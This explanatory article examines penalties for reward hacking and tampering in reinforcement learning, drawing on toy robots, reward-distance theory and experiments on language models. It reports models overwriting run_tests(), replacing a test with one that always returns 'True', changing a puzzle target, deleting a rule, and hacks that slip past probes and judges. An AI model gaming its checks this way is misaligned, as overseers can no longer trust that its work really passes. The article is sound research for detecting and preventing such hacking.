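Each of these penalties depends on the difference between the observed reward and the true reward, which can arise without tampering. Suppose an honest robot removes 6 units of dirt per step, but its sensor is noisy and reads 7 half of the time and 5 the other half. Under the signed penalty, the robot still receives 6 on average, whatever the weight. At a weight of 2, it receives an average of 5 under the one-sided penalty and 4 under the absolute penalty. Under either of those two, it would learn to prefer places where the sensor is steadier, even if they have somewhat less dirt to remove. A badly specified reward, like the points in the boat race, also differs from the true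 reward without any tampering.

Tampering can also occur without a gap between the observed and true rewards. In *Steering RL Training*, the language model Qwen3-4B trained on programming problems and could overwrite run_tests(), a function that evaluated its answers. It learned to exploit this loophole in every run, within about 80 to 100 training steps, and did so 79% of the time in the evaluation environment. If a model overwrites its grader and also solves the problem, both rewards are 1. A penalty on the gap is then zero at any weight, and training reinforces the overwriting along with the correct solution. If the model overwrites the grader again when its solution is wrong, it still receives an observed reward of 1.

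Such cases need a flat penalty and a detector that looks for the tampering itself. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic task, a wrong answer can get a high score only if the model has edited one of two files, so comparing the files detects every instance.

Tampering sometimes closes the gap between observed and true reward. The robot in the room with the faulty sensor receives −2 for honest work under the one-sided penalty, but would receive 6 if it repaired the sensor. The repair counts as reward tampering because it changes the process that produces the observed reward, although the owner would probably welcome it. Everitt and Hutter note that whether an action tampers with a reward function depends on which part of the environment one regards as the reward function, and that an ordinary MDP doesn't specify this. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*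 (2022), also find the line between tampering and gaming imprecise. If the state records the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle forbid all of it, and would be flawed if it still rewarded any.

### Gaps that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster, which is called reward shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points overall and a move back loses 1. The bicycle can then earn 1 point per round trip indefinitely without reaching the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but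 did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

Charging 3 points for each move away solves the problem, because a round trip then costs 2 points, as it did originally. Ng, Harada and Russell generalized this idea. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Additions of this form do not change which policies are best. If Q*(s, a) is the highest return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, shaping changes it to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The amount subtracted is the same for every action in that state, so the best action stays the best. No other kind of addition is always safe. As Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, state the result, any other addition will lead to an entirely different set of best policies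 for some reward function and some environment.

If the observed reward is the true reward R* plus a potential-based shaping term F, the gap between the two rewards is F, which may be nonzero at every step even without tampering. The signed penalty does no harm in this case, because it leaves R* + (1 − λ)F, which is the true reward shaped by a different potential, but the one-sided and absolute penalties can do harm.

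Suppose that two routes lead to the same goal without discounting, and each step costs 1. The short route takes 5 steps. The potential falls by 3 on the first step and then rises by 12 over the other four. The long route takes 8 steps, and the potential never falls but rises by 9 in all. Leaving out the reward at the goal, the returns are:

| Route | True return | Signed, λ = 2 | One-sided, λ = 2 | Absolute, λ = 2 |
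|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −5 | −14 | −20 | −26 |
| Long | −8 | −17 | −17 | −17 |

The one-sided and absolute penalties make the agent take the longer route. A designer who added the shaping term F can avoid this by subtracting it from the observed reward before measuring the gap.

### Distances between reward functions

The size of the gap between two reward functions is a poor way to predict, before training, whether the gap matters. Doubling every reward can create large gaps without changing the agent's preferences. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs creates only tiny gaps but makes the best policy the worst.

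Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, a measure of the distance between reward functions that ignores shaping and scale. It converts each reward function into a standard form in which any shaping cancels out, then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of possible transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and at most 1. In *STARC* (2023), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues developed a family of measures that also ignore differences that average out over the possible results of an action. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that, in a common version of the measure, a distance near 1 means the rankings are roughly opposite, and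 most pairs of reward functions have a distance close to 0.5, which means they are unrelated.

When the STARC distance between the true reward function and another reward function is small, an agent that switches to any policy that scores higher under the other function can lose only a little true reward, relative to the possible range, while at a large distance some such switch loses a lot. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC measure of the same general design.

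These distances are hard to use against tampering. Each one gives a single number for two whole reward functions, so a designer can't use it to penalise a particular act. It may also give little weight to the states that matter most. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most proportional to the EPIC distance times a constant K, but K must be large if the best policies often make transitions that are rare in the sample. If the robot with the short-circuiting shower stands in it permanently, but only one in 10,000 sampled transitions happens there, K is at least 10,000, and even a very small distance guarantees almost nothing about the regret.

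Noise is also a problem for the absolute penalty. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the real distance was zero. The estimates still ranked the tested reward functions correctly. The researchers think the error probably arose because the estimate adds up absolute values, which "makes all noise positive". For the same reason, the absolute penalty penalises a robot that has a noisy sensor but hasn't tampered with its reward.

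### Rewards that an agent cannot hack

The penalized reward is itself a stand-in for the true one, so one can ask whether it is ever completely safe to optimize. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. With J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected return under each, this means

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are *unhackable* if changing the policy to score higher on one never lowers the score on the other.

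In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room at 1. A proxy reward that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot can only clean a room or leave it uncleaned. The robot may still miss the kitchen, but this proxy never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

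This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with a probability of 0.5 and does nothing else, and another cleans the attic with a probability of 0.4 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives them 0.5 and 0.4, while the owner values them at 0.5 and 1.4. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The same holds when the agent can choose only among nearly optimal policies, or only among nearly deterministic ones.

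By contrast, they prove that for any finite set of policies, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem needs another condition, because no such partner exists if the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line. A policy's visit counts are the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted.

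The result for random policies implies that a penalized reward is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. The signed penalty produces this ranking at a weight of 1, but aversion to tampering generally rules it out. For example, the understating robot removes 6 units of dirt and reports 3, while a lazy but honest robot removes 4 and reports 4. At a weight of 2, the understating robot receives 3 under the one-sided penalty and −3 under the absolute penalty, while the lazy one receives 4 under both. Both penalties therefore favour the robot that removes less dirt. A designer may accept this in order to deter tampering.

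Skalse, Howe and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an agent is unlikely to find by optimizing the proxy. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Hackable rewards also don't always lead to hacking. In experiments they cite by Pan and colleagues, optimizing hand-made proxy rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

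*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose that the cleaning robot's reference policy removes 5 units of dirt per step and that the rewards correlate well enough. Without a penalty, the robot prefers inflation and removes only 2 units, so the observed reward is hackable. At a weight of 2, none of the three penalties leaves the reward hackable, because the behaviour each one favours removes 6 units. This is true even of the signed penalty, which favours understatement, in which the robot tampers with its sensor at every step.

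## A flat penalty tested with exact knowledge of the true reward

The robots in these examples always find the best available option, but language models learn by trial and error and may not. Khalifa and colleagues used their arithmetic task, Countdown-Code, to see what a penalty does to real models.

In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. In Countdown-Code, the model receives two short Python files. The first, solution.py, contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression. The second, test.py, contains a function that checks whether the expression follows the rules and reaches the target. The model reasons in writing and then returns both files in full, with its edits. The model is told that it gets a reward only if the test passes and the format is right.

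The observed reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned solution and 0 if it doesn't. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. In one puzzle the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. A trained model tried a few combinations, wrote that none of the simple ones worked, and replaced the test with a function that always returns "True". Another model left the test alone but changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. (The puzzle does have a solution: 83 − 96/6 − 10.)

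Checking a solution takes a single calculation, even when finding it took many attempts. The designer keeps a copy of the original puzzle that the model can't edit and evaluates the expression against it. This needs no human or AI judge, and no hidden tests that might miss a bug. The gap between observed and true reward is 1 when a hack succeeds and 0 when the model solves the puzzle or fails honestly. It could be −1 only if the model found a correct expression and also broke the test.

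### Which models learned to cheat

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with GRPO on the observed reward, plus a small reward for correct formatting. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six became better at the puzzles, even though the loophole was available throughout training.

The result changed when the models first went through supervised fine-tuning, a common earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate written examples. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 examples, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as developers often do. About 1.2% of these were cheats, because o4-mini had sometimes rewritten the test when it couldn't find a solution, and those examples passed too.

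After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several of the larger ones learned to exploit the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack without the examples, ended with a hacking rate of 96.3%, and its true reward fell as it hacked more. Qwen3-8B took longer but also ended above 96%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Two of the smaller models stayed below 20%, but when the researchers raised the share of cheating examples to 5%, small models reliably learned to hack too.

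A few examples can have this effect because GRPO can reinforce only what the model already does sometimes. Once the model samples a hack, the hack gets a reward of 1 nearly every time, while an honest attempt gets 1 only if it succeeds.

### The penalized reward

Khalifa and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty p whenever an answer passed the test without solving the puzzle. They tried values of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The table also includes the two extremes and, for each value, the lowest chance of success at which an honest attempt earns more on average than a hack.

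| p | Solved | Hacked | Failed honestly | Honest attempt earns more if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every successful hack has a gap of 1, so the flat penalty p is equivalent here to a one-sided penalty on the gap with weight λ = p. At p = 1, a hack earns 0, like an honest failure, and the model receives the true reward, except for a correct expression returned with a broken test, which earns 0 at any p. At every smaller p, a hack earns 1 − p more than an honest failure.

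To see when honest work pays, suppose that an honest attempt succeeds with probability q and a hack always passes the test. The honest attempt earns q on average and the hack earns 1 − p, so honesty pays when

p > 1 − q

This is the same threshold as for the cleaning robot, with an honest reward of q, a hacking reward of 0 and a gap of 1. At q = 0.8, p must exceed 0.2, so even the smallest penalty in the experiment, 0.25, is enough: the honest attempt earns 0.8 and the hack earns 0.75. At q = 0.3, p must exceed 0.7. A penalty of 0.50 leaves the hack ahead by 0.5 to 0.3, while a penalty of 0.75 puts the honest attempt ahead by 0.3 to 0.25.

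In practice q varies from puzzle to puzzle, so a model could solve the easy ones and hack the hard ones. During training, q also rises if the model keeps trying to solve the puzzles, so a penalty that was too small at first may become large enough. A model that starts hacking early gets less of this practice.

### Hacking as a last resort

The condition assumes that the model has to choose between honest work and hacking in advance, which isn't so in Countdown-Code. The model can try to solve the puzzle, check its own arithmetic, and rewrite the test only if it has failed. o4-mini's cheating examples followed this pattern, and so did the answer to the puzzle with the target of 57. The average reward for this strategy is

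q + (1 − q)(1 − p)

which is greater than q whenever p is below 1 and the model sometimes fails. At q = 0.3 and p = 0.75, honest work alone earns 0.3, hacking alone earns 0.25, and hacking as a last resort earns 0.475. So a penalty above 1 − q gives the model a reason to attempt the puzzle but no reason to accept failure. At p = 1 it gains nothing by hacking after a failed attempt, and above 1 it loses by it.

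GRPO makes the shortfall worse, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a puzzle is too hard for the model, and two of its eight answers are hacks while the other six fail honestly. Without a penalty, each hack gets an advantage of about +1.7. A penalty of 0.75 cuts each hack's reward to a quarter, but it also cuts the group's average and standard deviation to a quarter, so each hack's advantage is still about +1.7. On puzzles the model never solves, a penalty below 1 therefore has practically no effect on the update.

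The size of the penalty does matter when some answers in the group are right. In a group of eight with four correct answers, two hacks and two failures, each hack gets an advantage of about +0.15 at p = 0.25 and −0.70 at p = 0.75. Larger penalties should therefore reduce hacking more, but no penalty below 1 is likely to eliminate it.

### What the penalties did

Khalifa and colleagues tested the penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible of their models, after fine-tuning on the contaminated examples. All three penalties cut the hacking rate from 96.3% to below 20%, and larger penalties cut it more. The true reward recovered and kept improving throughout training.

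The condition fits these results fairly well. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the same model reached a true reward of about 0.78. If that is roughly its q by the end of training, p has to exceed 0.22, and even the smallest penalty is just above that. A model that solved 78% of the puzzles and hacked the rest would have a hacking rate of 22%, so some of the remaining hacking may have been on puzzles the model couldn't solve.

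None of these penalties reached 1. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tried weights on both sides of it. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, with instructions that permitted shortcuts, and multiplied the penalty weight by a score between 0 and 1 from a detector that reads the model's internal states. The detector is imperfect, unlike the check in Countdown-Code. Some of the training problems had faulty tests that only a shortcut could pass, but the evaluation problems did not. The results over the first 120 steps were as follows:

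| Penalty weight | Cheating among passing solutions | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

A weight of 0.5 had almost no effect here, while a penalty of 0.50 worked in Countdown-Code. The difficulty of the tasks could explain the difference. Even under the strongest penalty, the model passed the programming tests honestly in only about 27% of attempts, and at q = 0.27 a penalty has to exceed 0.73. Jiang and colleagues themselves attribute the failure of weights of 1 or less to detected shortcuts that can still outrank an honest failure, which happens at a weight of 1 when the detector's score is below 1. Timing also mattered. In longer runs on problems with some mixture of correct and faulty tests, cheating at a weight of 1 had fallen to 0.0% by steps 260 to 360.

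### The other interventions

Khalifa and colleagues compared the penalties with three other methods on the same model. The simplest was an instruction not to modify the test. It suppressed hacking faster than the penalties, but it also hurt the model's performance on the puzzles. The true reward settled near 40% under a mild wording and fell to zero under a stricter one.

With another method, inoculation prompting, the designer instead adds text to the training instructions describing the loophole and how to use it, then removes the text after training. The model hacked nearly 100% of the time during training but almost never after the text was removed. Its true reward dropped early on and only partly recovered.

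Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best. Hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward, about 0.78, was the highest of any method. This can't be a complete solution, though, because two of the eight original models learned to hack without seeing any of the examples.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used Countdown-Code to test a method that doesn't use the true reward. They trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell example solutions from the trained model's own, and multiplied the observed reward by the discriminator's estimate of how likely an answer was to be one of the examples. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 1% of the time, compared with more than 96% when trained on the observed reward alone. It solved about 60% of the puzzles, nearly as many as a model trained directly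 on the true reward. The method worked even though one in ten of the examples was itself a cheat. The researchers suspect that once hacking became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an answer came from the trained model.

Multiplying the two scores cuts the reward for a hack to nearly zero once the discriminator recognizes it, as a flat penalty close to 1 would. When Damani and colleagues added the scores instead, a recognized hack still earned the full observed reward, so the incentive to hack remained, as it does when a flat penalty is too small.

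### Carry-over to other programming tasks

Reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code also made models cheat on other programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues tested them on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and on harder problems from LeetCodeDataset. For each HumanEval problem, the model saw up to three of the test cases, and the rest were hidden. The hacking rate here is the share of cheats among solutions that pass all the visible tests.

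For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this rate was 0.03 on HumanEval before any of the training and 0.38 after training without a penalty. Larger penalties in Countdown-Code consistently lowered the HumanEval rate, to as low as 0.15. On LeetCodeDataset, the rate fell from 0.14 to 0.03.

These figures are less certain than the ones from Countdown-Code, because a solution that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may simply contain a bug. A separate language model, GPT-5-nano, judged which solutions were cheats. When human annotators checked solutions from the model trained without a penalty, they agreed with GPT-5-nano on 86% of the HumanEval solutions and 90% of the LeetCode ones.

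The type of cheating was different too. In one HumanEval problem, the task was to find a number's largest divisor smaller than the number itself. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and the model wrote a function that always returns 1. The penalty in Countdown-Code never applied to anything like this, yet it made such cheating less common. The model may have learned a general tendency to avoid exploiting tests. A simpler explanation is that the penalty changed what the model mostly practised during training, from hacks to solving puzzles.

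### What the designer needs to know

Khalifa and colleagues also compare the methods by the information each one requires:

| Method | What the designer needs | When |
|---|---|---|
| Removing cheating examples | True reward | Once, before training |
| Flat penalty | Whether the model tampered | For every answer during training |
| Training on the true reward | True reward | For every answer during training |

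Removing the cheats meant checking 15,599 examples once, while reinforcement learning required checks on 160,000 answers (4,000 puzzles, eight answers to each, five passes through the data). The paper therefore recommends cleaning the examples where possible and using a penalty otherwise.

The researchers calculated the penalty from the true reward. They point out that comparing the files before and after would have been enough, since a wrong answer passes only if the model has tampered with one of them.

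The designer needs the same knowledge to apply a penalty of any size. If comparing files is enough to apply a penalty of 0.75, it is also enough to apply one of 1 or 2. Comparing files works because the original test is always right, so the observed reward can be too high only after tampering. A designer in that position has little reason to set the penalty below 1, although the paper treats p = 1 as the demanding case because it amounts to training on the true reward.

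The designer could also run the original test on the model's expression and ignore the edited copy, which gives the true reward without a penalty. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping tests in files that the model can't write to. Countdown-Code leaves its test files writable so that researchers can study what happens when a model can edit its own tests.

### Where comparing files would fail

A file comparison also flags an answer that edits the test but solves the puzzle, even though the experiment's formula gives that answer full reward. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses this kind of rule, counting any change to the test files as reward hacking even if the final answer is correct.

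In ordinary software work, however, editing tests is often part of the job. A programmer who fixes a bug usually adds a test for it, and changing how a function works may require changing the old tests. For this reason, *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a coding agent, treats overlap between the agent's files and the hidden tests as usually legitimate. Its detector looks for more specific signs, such as a deleted or weakened check. A flat penalty for every edit to a test would teach an agent to stop writing tests.

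An agent can also cheat without touching the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several ways in software tasks, including downloading the published fix for a bug and writing code that works only for the visible tests. Comparing the test files would not have exposed the function that always returned 1 on HumanEval, for example. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, therefore combines a check for edited test files with hidden tests and a language model as judge.

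The comparison also has to cover everything the model can change. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, repeated the Countdown-Code experiment on Qwen3-8B with a detector that recognized only tests rewritten to pass trivially. The penalty eliminated those rewrites, but the model learned to delete the rule that each number may be used only once, which it did in about 26% of its answers. Changing the penalty's size made little difference because the detector never flagged the new hack.

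## How accurate the oracle has to be

In Countdown-Code, the designer can always tell a successful hack from an honest solution, but most detectors miss some hacks and flag some honest work. Both errors reduce the advantage of honest work over hacking, so the designer needs a larger penalty to get the same effect.

### The condition with errors

As before, passing the test earns 1, a hack always passes, and an honest attempt passes with probability q. Suppose the detector flags a hack with probability d and an honest attempt with probability f, and each flag costs p. On average a hack then earns 1 − dp and an honest attempt earns q − fp, so honest work pays when

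p > (1 − q)/(d − f)

An exact oracle has d = 1 and f = 0, which gives the error-free condition p > 1 − q. If d equals f, the flags contain no information about hacking and no penalty works. If d is below f, a larger penalty makes hacking more attractive.

This simplified model assumes that the errors are random and that their rates stay fixed during training. It also assumes that q is the same for all problems and that the agent chooses in advance between honest work and hacking.

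If an oracle's verdict is flipped at random 10% of the time, its accuracy is 90%. It flags 90% of hacks and 10% of honest attempts, so d − f is 0.8. Each additional percentage point of error lowers d − f by 0.02, because the oracle misses more hacks and also penalizes more honest attempts.

| Accuracy | d − f | Penalty needed at q = 0.35 | A penalty of 1 is enough if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
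| 100% | 1 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.63 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0 | none works | never |

Deterring a hack that follows a failed attempt takes a larger penalty. An honest failure earns −fp and a hack earns 1 − dp, so the penalty p must exceed 1/(d − f), which is 1.25 at 90% accuracy and 2.5 at 70%.

Statisticians call the difference d − f Youden's index. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO with a checker that makes random errors and whose verdict is the whole reward. Their index is the probability that the checker accepts a right answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the index is positive, training drives out the wrong answers. If it is zero, training favours neither right nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, the wrong answers take over. When they trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial checker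 errors, accuracy rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. With a positive index, the errors mainly slowed learning. A penalty for hacking needs more than a positive index, because it has to overcome the hack's initial lead of 1 − q.

### Checking one attempt in ten

The same condition covers an oracle that is always right but that the designer consults on only one attempt in ten. Then d is 0.1 and f is 0, so the penalty p must exceed 10(1 − q), which is 7 at q = 0.3. A penalty of 1 is enough only if the agent already succeeds more than 90% of the time. If the checks are only 90% accurate, d is 0.09 and f is 0.01, and the penalty at q = 0.3 must exceed 8.75.

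These thresholds are for average rewards, which GRPO doesn't train on. Suppose a group of 16 answers contains four hacks and 12 honest failures, and the designer subtracts 10 from the reward of each hack they check. A hack's average reward is then 0, the same as an honest failure's. But in about two thirds of such groups the designer checks none of the hacks, and each one gets an advantage of +1.7. If the designer checks exactly one, that hack gets −3.8 and the other three get +0.6 each. Across all cases, a hack's average advantage is about +0.9, so training still favours hacking.

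Raising the penalty hardly helps, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that grows with the penalty. Even an unlimited penalty would leave the average at about +0.85 in this group. A designer who relies on occasional checks would do better to leave out the division, so that the size of the update stays proportional to the reward.

### The Qwen3-4B experiments

*Steering RL Training*, the December 2025 post about Qwen3-4B and its overwritten test function, compared several detectors on one task. Wong, Engels and Nanda extended their post in November 2026 with *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which repeated each condition ten times instead of three.

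The task is to solve medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Before training, Qwen3-4B solves about 20% of the training problems. An answer earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. The prompt mentions that a function named run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but not that the model can replace it.

The researchers count an answer as a hack if it passes its own version of the tests but fails the original ones. Before training, the model overwrote the function in 0.09% of its answers. After training without any intervention, 79% of its evaluation answers were hacks, and another 14% overwrote the function but also solved the problem. The evaluation used different names for the function, so the model had not simply memorized one name.

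In the post, the researchers trained the model for 200 steps, three times per condition. They responded to a flag in one of two ways. The penalty subtracted 3 points, the same as the task reward, so it corresponds to p = 1. Screening left the flagged answer out of the training update. The flags came from one of these sources:

- The exact oracle, which ran the original tests.
- The same oracle with some verdicts flipped at random, for an accuracy of 90% or 70%.
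- A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.
- A judge, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each answer and gave a verdict of yes or no.

For comparison, they also trained a baseline model without the loophole. The results were as follows:

| Source of flags | Hacking with penalty | Hacking with screening | Coding performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact oracle | About 0% | 0.9% | Above the baseline with both |
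| Oracle at 90% or 70% | 15% at 90% (1 of 3 runs learned to hack); no run above 20% at 70% | More than with the penalty | Fell with accuracy, further with the penalty |
| Probe | 0% | 1 of 3 runs learned to hack | Better than with the judge |
| Judge | No run above 20% | 2 of 3 runs learned to hack | Well below the exact oracle and the probe |

The detector's accuracy affected coding more clearly than it affected hacking. Across the runs, the correlation between accuracy and the model's final coding performance was 0.75 with penalties and 0.83 with screening. At equal accuracy, coding performance was 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with penalties. When the detector wrongly flags an honest answer, screening only discards it, while a penalty discourages everything in it, because GRPO applies one score to the whole answer.

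Oracle accuracy had no significant relation to hacking. In most runs, hacking either stayed near zero or jumped to 40–60%, and with three runs per condition, a single jump changes the average a lot. In all, four screening runs and one penalty run ended above 20%.

Screening can increase the effect of the few hacks it misses, as happened in one of the screening failures. The probe came to flag more than half of the answers, which left few to train on, so the hacks it missed came to make up most of each update.

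### Does the condition fit?

At 90% accuracy and with a penalty equal to the task reward, the simplified model predicts that honest attempts earn more than hacks only when q is above 0.2, which is about where Qwen3-4B starts. At q = 0.2, a hack earns an average of 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 points. Wong and colleagues estimate that Qwen3-4B solves about 35% of problems by the time hacking usually takes off, which raises the honest average to about 1.25. With averages this close, one failure in three runs is plausible.

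The failed run also illustrates hacking as a last resort. *Steering RL Training* compares the 0.8 points for a hack with the 0.5 that a wrong answer earns for its formatting, so the model still gets more reward by hacking when it can't solve a problem. False flags widen the gap by lowering the average reward for an honest failure to 0.2. The post proposes a penalty of 4 points, which is 1.33 times the task reward and just above the 1.25 that the simplified model requires. This penalty would bring the average reward for a hack down to −0.1, but it would also make each false flag reduce the reward by more.

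The result at 70% accuracy doesn't fit the condition. At q = 0.2, a hack earns 1.4 points on average and an honest attempt earns 0.2, so hacking should have won, yet it never rose above 20% in any of the three penalty runs. This may be partly because the runs lasted only 200 steps. Without a penalty, a hack's lead is twice as large, and the model still needs 80 to 100 steps to learn it. The condition determines which behaviour earns more on average, but not how soon the model finds it. Hacking can also come back after it seems to have gone. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) reports a reproducible rebound in both of the models it trained on tasks where the evaluation code could be rewritten.

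### Why exact screening let tampering grow

Screening with the exact oracle removed every hack from the training data, but hacking still rose slightly. In the larger set of runs, Wong and colleagues found that four out of ten learned to hack under exact screening.

The oracle flags an answer only if it overwrites the tests and also fails the original ones. Answers that overwrite the tests but also solve the problem stay in the training data with full reward, so the model gets no signal that overwriting is bad. As overwriting becomes more common, more of the model's wrong answers also overwrite the tests, which makes them hacks.

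A simple calculation suggests that screening can even encourage overwriting the tests. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems and every fake test passes. Of ten answers that overwrite the tests, two are right and eight are hacks. Screening removes the eight hacks, leaving two answers that average 3.5 points. Of ten answers that leave the tests alone, two score 3.5 and eight score 0.5, for an average of 1.1. Overwriting therefore correlates with success in the data that reaches the training update.

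With an exact penalty of 3 points, the eight hacks stay in the data and score 0.5 each, so the average is 1.1 with or without overwriting. This removes the false advantage but doesn't penalize overwriting itself. A detector that flagged every overwritten test would avoid the problem under either method. For similar reasons, Wong and colleagues later combined screening with a more sensitive detector, to also remove many of the attempts that don't count as hacks.

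### Why a less accurate probe did better

The hacking rate stayed at 0% when the penalty was based on the probe, even though the probe was right only 80% of the time during training. The rate averaged 15% with the oracle at 90% accuracy. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may recognize precursors of hacking, but leaves the question open.

Accuracy is also misleading here because each probe run produced about 51,000 answers, of which at most three were hacks. An accuracy of 80% therefore means that the probe flagged about 20% of honest answers, and it depends very little on how many hacks the probe would catch. If the probe caught nearly all of them, its d − f was about 0.8, the same as for the oracle at 90%, so the two are equally good under the simplified model.

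They would still make different kinds of errors. The oracle at 90% misses one hack in ten at random, and each missed hack earns the full 3.5 points, so GRPO can reinforce it. The failed run started to go wrong at around step 50, when a few hacks went undetected. A detector that catches every hack and errs only on honest answers leaves GRPO no rewarded hacks to reinforce, but the model learns the task more slowly.

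The judge may have worked in a similar way. Its accuracy fell to about 50% during training, but it caught 85–95% of hacks. If hacks were rare, it must have flagged around half of the honest answers, which would explain why the penalty prevented hacking but also hurt coding performance so much. But the comparison between the probe and the oracle depends on a single failed run.

### Why exact penalties beat training without the loophole

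Models trained with the loophole and an exact oracle solved more test problems than the baseline, which never had the loophole. The researchers did not expect this result, which held for both the penalty and screening. They suggest that the baseline model might also learn something like attempted hacking that is hard to detect, such as defining evaluation functions that have no effect. They also suggest that hacking may tend to accompany poor reasoning, so discouraging one also discourages the other. They did not test either idea.

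The difference was statistically significant, but the test pooled the three runs and compared average scores problem by problem. It therefore shows that these particular models were better than the baseline, but doesn't account for how much the results might have differed with another three runs. In the later paper, Wong and colleagues are less optimistic about interventions in general, concluding that none of their methods fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

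### What changed with ten runs

The 2026 paper trains for 400 steps instead of 200, and several of the post's results look different:

| | December 2025 post | November 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Screening with the exact oracle | 0.9% hacking on average | 4 of 10 runs learned to hack |
| Penalty from a probe | No run learned to hack | Most runs learned to hack |
| Penalty from a judge | No run above 20% | Most runs learned to hack |
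| Better way to use a probe | Penalty | Screening |

The post and the paper also used different detectors. The post's probe was trained on examples of test tampering in similar problems, while the paper's standard probe was trained on general datasets about deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from the coding task itself, it suppressed hacking again. The post's result for the probe therefore depended on having examples of the hack in advance, which a designer would not have for an unknown loophole.

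The judge in the paper was Qwen3 235B, whose prompt described reward hacking only in general terms. The model trained with the judge's penalties solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than the baseline without the loophole. Oracles with random errors at 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as the probe and the judge, even where the latter had been just as accurate before training.

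The paper gives the detectors' error rates on a separate set of answers, which makes it possible to calculate the penalty that the simplified model requires. A penalty of 1 equals the task reward:

| Detector | Hacks flagged (d) | Honest answers flagged (f) | Penalty needed at q = 0.2 | Penalty needed at q = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
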